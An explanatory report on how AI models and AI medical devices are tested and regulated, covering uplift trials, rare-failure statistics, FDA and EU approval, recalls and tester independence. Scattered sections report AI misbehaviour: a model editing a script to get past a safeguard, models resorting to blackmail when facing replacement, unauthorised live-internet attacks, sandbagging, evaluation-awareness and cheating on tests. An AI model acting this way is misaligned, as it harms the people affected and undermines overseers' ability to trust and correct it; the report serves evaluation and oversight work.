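Results from large sets of tasks are more precise. To estimate the standard error, the institute calculates the model's success rate on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a set had 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error would be 4 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 8 points either side of the average. Running each task a thousand times instead of ten would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the testers chose.

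A score can measure very precisely how a model does on a fixed set of questions and still be an unreliable estimate of how it would do on other questions of the same kind. Evaluators often confuse the two, according to Future Ethics' summary of a NIST report. The report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is.

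### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that outscores biologists on written questions might still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. The most direct way to find out is to observe beginners doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff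 who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models tested, but it provides little evidence either way about a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results tended to favour AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group got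 further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the data, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

UK AISI found a much stronger effect in a study of written plans. Non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people using only the internet. Writing a good plan evidently takes different skills from carrying it out. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. The models also often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials.

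UK AISI reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies did better the more they used the model, but Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture. Even where a link exists, heavier use may not be the cause, since persistent people could both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Neither had authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which limits how far anyone could have influenced the result. The trial's age is a bigger problem, because it tested models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since then.

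### Why NIST keeps its test data private

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, they may be in that text, in which case the model's score will partly reflect memory. Evaluators call this contamination. It can happen without cheating, since copies of popular tests spread across websites and end up in training data by accident.

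In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that deals with this by never releasing the data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) explains that organisations submit suitable data along with a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. Developers learn how their models compared without seeing the questions. Because the data stays private, NIST can also use material that its owners wouldn't want to publish. It treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

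The platform is small so far, having started with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video, so they measure model performance and have little to do with danger. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions against expecting similar scores on new data or tasks and says that a result is not an endorsement.

Outsiders can't check private questions for errors or bias, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. That seems a reasonable trade-off when the tester is a neutral public body, but much less reasonable when it is a company that also sells models.

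### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

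A model that completes 300 test conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. A model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

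A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 test conversations. Yet if people have a billion conversations with the model after release, it will happen about 10,000 times. The tester would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release.

Real failure rates can be low enough that a small test will probably miss them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. In one flagged case, the model changed a script to get past a safeguard on a live system. A test with 300 such tasks would have had about an 83% chance of producing no serious flags. OpenAI's own safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), states that an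 absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The 3/*n* rule can also understate the failure rate, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty prompts run ten times each are not 300 independent trials, since repeating them won't reveal a failure that only a different prompt would trigger.

Testers are more likely to find faults if they choose prompts they expect to cause failures instead of sampling at random. An expert working this way may find in an afternoon a fault that random sampling would miss for months, but the result does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. Only public use is a large enough trial for very rare failures, so user reports matter even after excellent testing.

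### Objections to the tests, and the testers' replies

Critics can fairly say that the tasks don't resemble the real world. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that The Last Ones had no active defences. A large company, by contrast, has people and software watching for intruders. The commercial testing firm Irregular used a range of targets, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

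UK AISI accepts that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real conditions, so it combines methods. It uses quick automated tests to decide where to spend time on simulations, expert attacks and studies with people. Outsiders can also compare the scores with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public record and concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

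An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. Critics said this of an Anthropic study in which models about to be replaced sometimes resorted to blackmail. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, one of the researchers, Lynch, conceded that the team had removed other options until the harmful one looked best, but said that the models could always have accepted being replaced. Another, Evan Hubinger, said that the team had been open about the study being a stress test. Both replies are fair, but although such a study can show that a behaviour is possible, it gives almost no idea how common it is.

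Test conditions can differ from the product as well as from the world. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise with internet access on and the developers' filters off, to match what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI noted that the public doesn't get these models with this combination of settings, so the result is a warning about the underlying models but a poor estimate of what customers will see. Testing a finished system, with its filters and tools in place, would give a better estimate, but UK AISI says evaluators haven't yet agreed on how to do it.

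Weak prompting or too small a token budget hides a model's abilities. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models work in, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the most advanced models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours, and that this rose to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

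The institute now tests at several budgets and plots success against spending. If the curve is still rising at the end, the score is only a minimum. If it has levelled off, as every model's did on a set of healthcare questions, spending more probably wouldn't raise the score. This method deals well with the problem of budgets but less completely with prompting. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate can't show what a better scaffold would achieve.

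A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. It could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, sometimes so subtly that automated monitors miss it. For the Trends Report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, though, models recognized the test and acted differently. It is difficult to hide a test from a model. In April 2026, an AI agent in the institute's sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

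Models also inflate their scores by cheating, for instance by looking up solutions online or attacking the software that runs the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts by every model tested, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about it didn't work well, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

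Testers mainly guard against cheating and sandbagging by reading transcripts of the tests. UK AISI staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results they publish, and say that, to their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This review is a fairly convincing defence against cheating, which usually leaves a trail of commands, but it is weaker against sandbagging, which may leave none. UK AISI has also tried using probes to detect signs of sandbagging inside the network. These worked well on small models and less well on a larger one doing a complex task. The International Network says that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and that measuring this remains an open problem.

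Testing takes time, and developers want to launch. UK AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for a light automated test, another one to two weeks for a standard one, and several weeks for the most thorough. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone, longer than the 30 days of government access in the American framework. Testers can save time by preparing everything in advance and by using a tool the institute released in 2026, which stops running tasks once an estimate is precise enough. The institute has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version of the model, though it admits that nobody has settled how similar the two must be. These measures can't speed up studies that must wait for people to learn or cells to grow, so a pre-release test will usually have to rely on trials of older models for that evidence.

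A developer can also change the model after the test, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. The International Network advises evaluators to record the exact version and settings so that readers know what the result applies to. In 2024 UK AISI wrote that a more sophisticated approach than its own would include retesting after significant changes, such as further training or a new connection to other software. It also listed outside advances as a reason to retest, because a better scaffold published by someone else can make a model more capable even if its developer has changed nothing.

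## Legal approval before sale for AI medical devices and high-risk systems

The law requires companies to complete a procedure before selling medical devices, whereas tests of frontier models rarely decide whether a company may release them. To sell software that finds tumours on scans, a company generally needs FDA authorisation in the United States and has to complete a conformity assessment in the European Union. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will extend this kind of duty to other uses with serious consequences, such as hiring and lending.

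### Three routes to the American market

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device; other software can go on sale without FDA review. Congress has excluded administrative programs, patient records and lifestyle apps unrelated to disease from the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It has also excluded some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA recently updated its guidance on wellness products and advisory software, and the Congressional Research Service describes its approach as "somewhat deregulatory".

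If software meets the legal definition of a medical device, its route to market depends on its risk. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and most AI devices are in Class II.

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in 2025, 96% had come through this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The maker of software that detects bleeding on brain scans, for example, would typically run it on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare its accuracy with the predicate's. Lee, Kramer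 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance doesn't require a prospective study, which would follow patients from the time doctors start using the software on them.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law puts it in Class III by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead request De Novo classification by submitting evidence that the device works and that known precautions can control its risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with "special controls", testing and labelling requirements that every later device of that type must also meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate, so competitors can use the cheaper 510(k) route.

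In December 2023, the FDA classified software that analyses pictures from a swallowed camera, with special controls for risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The classification applied from then on, but the agency did not add it to the federal rulebook until 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the most demanding, and few AI devices have needed it. The maker has to produce clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective, and can't rely on similarity to an older product.

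In all three routes the maker designs, pays for and reports the studies. FDA staff review them and can ask for more, but they seldom test the device themselves. Their review can still hold up an application. In an April 2026 decision, the FDA looked back at several years of clearances for one type of radiology software. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that staff had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the maker's performance testing or results. Many of the makers had already obtained authorisation for similar software.

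A reviewer can tell from the documents if a maker tested on too few scans or chose a poor reference diagnosis. The reviewer will find it much harder to judge from those documents how well the software will work at a small clinic with an old scanner if the maker never tested it there.

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

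### Permission for changes that haven't happened yet

The FDA's system was designed for devices that stay much the same after sale, so a significant change normally needs a new submission. That suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let a maker describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

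The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their likely impact.

A hypothetical company, for example, makes software that flags bleeding on brain scans. Its plan lists two changes: retraining the software once a year on new scans, and making it work with a third brand of scanner. The company promises to test each new version on 300 scans that show bleeding and 700 that don't, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release a version only if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of bleeds the software catches) is entirely above 90% and false alarms haven't increased. In the impact assessment, the company notes that retraining mostly on adults' scans could make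 the software worse for children, so it will report children's results separately.

The first retrained version catches 285 of the 300 bleeds, or 95%. The confidence interval starts at about 92%, so if false alarms haven't increased, the company can release the version and tell hospitals what has changed. The next year's version catches 276, or 92%, but its interval starts at about 88%, which is too low, so the company has to keep the old version. If the company also wants the software to find blood clots, it needs a new submission however well the software scores, because the plan didn't include that use.

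This saves time and still limits what the maker can do, but it relies on the maker to run and grade its own tests after the FDA's review has ended. Developers can end up tuning software to any test they have already seen, so a good plan would require new scans each year instead of reusing the same thousand.

The FDA has encouraged makers to use these plans. The definition of one device type, software that takes measurements from medical images, includes such a plan. An order that took effect in June 2026 put this device type in Class II, so later makers can use the 510(k) route, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*.

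### Which devices get recalled

If clearance lets weak products through, some of them should later be recalled. To check this, Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. They found that 60 devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

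Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls were still uncommon, since 96.6% of the devices had none in their first year. But better testing before sale might have caught the faults that appeared so soon.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. If a validated device had a 4% chance of recall, for example, an unvalidated one would have about a 10% chance. The researchers counted a device as validated if its public FDA summary described a test on past patients' data or a prospective trial.

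The link is fairly strong, but it doesn't prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Some makers may have done studies that the public summaries leave out. The researchers also didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and faults in a widely used device are more likely to be noticed. That could partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, although Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches may be the reason. Twenty-seven of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards and had little to do with AI. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so it probably missed some faults.

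The numbers came from the FDA's own public records, and anyone can repeat the count. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm them, but that is a weak objection to figures that can be checked this way.

The researchers recommend requiring prospective studies before sale, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. Their data support requiring some clinical validation more strongly than they support requiring prospective studies. Recalled devices with no validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. Each group had too few recalled devices to settle whether prospective trials are worth the extra cost. Recall counts may also be the wrong measure of these trials' value, because a device can work as designed and still not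 help patients.

### A trial with 105,934 women

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is an example of stronger evidence. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software assigned each scan to one reader or two and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The software was Transpara 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

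The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years, mainly to learn whether the software led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. They had decided in advance that AI would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20.

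The trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction in later cancers that some reports drew from this result, since the interval includes both no difference and a modest increase. It shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and on others it did better. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.031), and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

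Testing the software on stored mammograms could have shown how accurate it was, but not how radiologists would work with it day after day or how many women would find a lump a year later. A cancer charity and public bodies funded the trial, which removes one reason to doubt the result.

This kind of evidence takes years to produce, though. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the full results, which covered only one version of one product, appeared in January 2026. No regulator could reasonably demand a new trial of that size for every update. The result may also not apply in countries where one radiologist normally reads each scan, as is common in the United States, because the software would have no second reader to replace.

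### Who assesses a high-risk system in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system (usually its maker) to show before sale that the system meets requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. No central EU agency approves AI devices one by one, and only some types of high-risk system need an outside check.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
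|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance and emotion recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that existing safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

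Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess the product itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider needs to see the documents unless an authority asks for them later. Mistakes in such software can keep people from getting jobs, yet the Act requires less outside review before sale than the FDA requires for a program that measures organs on a scan.

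Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, which checks the maker's quality system and technical file. Like the FDA, the notified body mostly reviews evidence that the maker has produced. The AI Act adds its requirements to this procedure instead of creating a second one, so a single assessment by one notified body covers both laws.

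AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product's own law requires outside assessment. Some product laws let makers follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, confirms that makers keep this option when they add high-risk AI. To use it, they must also have applied standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

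Some of those requirements duplicate existing device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip the duplicate requirements without lowering the level of protection. The amendment went further for machinery, whose AI requirements will come through the EU's machinery law instead.

It also makes the EU AI Office responsible for any outside assessment required when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly.

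### What the postponement changes

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU moved them because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. Makers can't follow a standard that hasn't been written, and notified bodies must be designated before they can assess systems.

The delay matters less for medical devices than for most other systems. Diagnostic software that a hospital buys in 2027 will still have been assessed under medical device law. But no earlier product law required anyone to assess hiring software before sale, so job applicants rejected by it have no such protection.

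Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. A maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This gives other makers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system safer. The Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't trigger a new one. But a system that went on sale before the deadline may never have had a first assessment under the Act.

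### Too little evidence or too much delay

Companies complain that the American system keeps useful products from patients. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition said that makers often offer Americans a cut-down product, cleared for only a few narrow tasks, because the process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software. Under the proposal, makers would have judged for themselves what monitoring after sale was enough.

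The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, and most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The agency answered that a doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software gives its opinion. After a suspicious mammogram, for instance, a biopsy may be the only way to find out. The agency added that success with one device doesn't show that a company can test the next one properly, and the FDA's record of putting applications on hold supports this.

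Harrison.ai had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its complaint could still be right. If AI-supported screening finds about seven more of every hundred cancers, as it did in Sweden, keeping good software from patients also does harm. But there is little evidence that 510(k) review causes much of this delay. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through that route in 2025, which doesn't suggest a blockage, though the figure excludes products that companies never submitted.

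The criticism that clearance requires too little is better supported. Both the recall study and the FDA's holds suggest that makers' testing is often inadequate. Still, a trial as rigorous as the Swedish one doesn't always have to come before sale. Transpara was already commercially available when that trial began. Clearances that expire without confirming evidence would make more companies run such trials while selling their products. But at expiry, the FDA would have to withdraw software that hospitals had come to depend on, perhaps only because a trial was running late.

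Regulators will soon face the same choice over generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up its dealings with the agency but doesn't permit its sale. In August the agency published a discussion paper on regulating such devices, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), though it worries about delay.

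The same two measures would make sense for older kinds of AI. Software that only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list could reasonably go on sale after a good test on stored scans, because the radiologist still reads every scan. Software that replaces a second reader needs something closer to the Swedish trial, because there may be nobody else to catch a cancer it misses.

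## What makes a tester independent

Companies that make medical software usually pay for the studies that regulators read, and in Europe they also pay the notified body. These payments may distort the results, but the size of the distortion is hard to measure. A group of economists measured it for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor, chosen and paid by the plant, visits in three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone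 and colleagues (2013) found that plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Each of those plants got a randomly assigned auditor, so it couldn't choose a lenient one or dismiss an honest one. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

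Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

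Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under one system with their reports under the other. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The repeat checks may have produced most of the effect, and an AI developer could argue on that basis that it should be free to go on choosing its own auditor.

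Repeat checks would also be weaker in AI auditing because there are so few audits. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that lied about all 15 would have about a 96% chance of at least one being checked. For an AI auditor that lied about both of its two clients, the chance would be 36%, so a regulator would need to repeat a much larger share of the auditor's work. The team repeating an audit would also need access to the same version of the model, and even then two competent teams might disagree about what the evidence means.

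### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The testers who checked Boeing's 737 MAX had excellent access but very little independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its work certifying aircraft. For the MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees, and the FAA supervised them. They knew the aircraft far better than any outsider could, but their careers depended on the company whose designs they were checking.

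The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the program more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn how much it had changed. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House transportation committee later published the results of a survey Boeing had run in 2016. Of the certifying employees who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

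Delegation was only one of the causes. The design itself was dangerous, and the committee also criticised the FAA's managers. There is also a serious practical argument for delegating. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system, but a law it passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturer's employees who do the delegated work, and bars the manufacturer from interfering with that work.

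### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI gets its money from the government rather than from developers, so it depends on whichever administration is in office. It has had a difficult year.

The November Associated Press article carried by ABC News reported that CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, although the United States has far more frontier developers to test. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have also left. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

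A tester's independence is harder to judge now that reports are no longer published, a change Congress began asking about in August. Outsiders can check published methods and results for signs that someone has softened them, but without publication they have to trust both the tester and whoever supervises it.

That supervision seems to be moving to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would transfer there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press's later account of informal reporting to a White House office came from two former officials who asked not to be named.

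Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. They have some reason to worry, because officials in the science and cyber offices have already taken positions on models and may not welcome test results that undermine those positions. In June the offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office was later reported to have asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI.

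Others think being close to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This hope is reasonable because CAISSI has a small budget and no permanent leader, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Neither news report describes a case in which the White House changed a result. But a larger budget wouldn't help anyone outside the government judge a model unless CAISSI also started publishing again.

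A public tester needs more than money and freedom from developers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators must be free to interpret and publish their results, able to run and repeat the tests, and secure enough to continue their work. They looked at three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model itself. Kenya's institute had no commercial ties to the developers, but it may not have been able to repeat the test without help.

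In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other places without a frontier developer of their own, and found that almost none of the public evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their results. By contrast, the Gujarat plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could fine or close them. Equally honest reports might have changed very little if the regulator had lacked those powers.

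### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The best-documented arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

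METR started work in August. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for the work at no charge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

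Even with limited access, METR found something that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had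 already crossed the threshold.

METR published its own, wider findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers.

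That explanation is plausible, since a description of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But a company could give the same explanation to hide something embarrassing, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell which it is. The agreement gives some protection against abuse, because it let METR reveal that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

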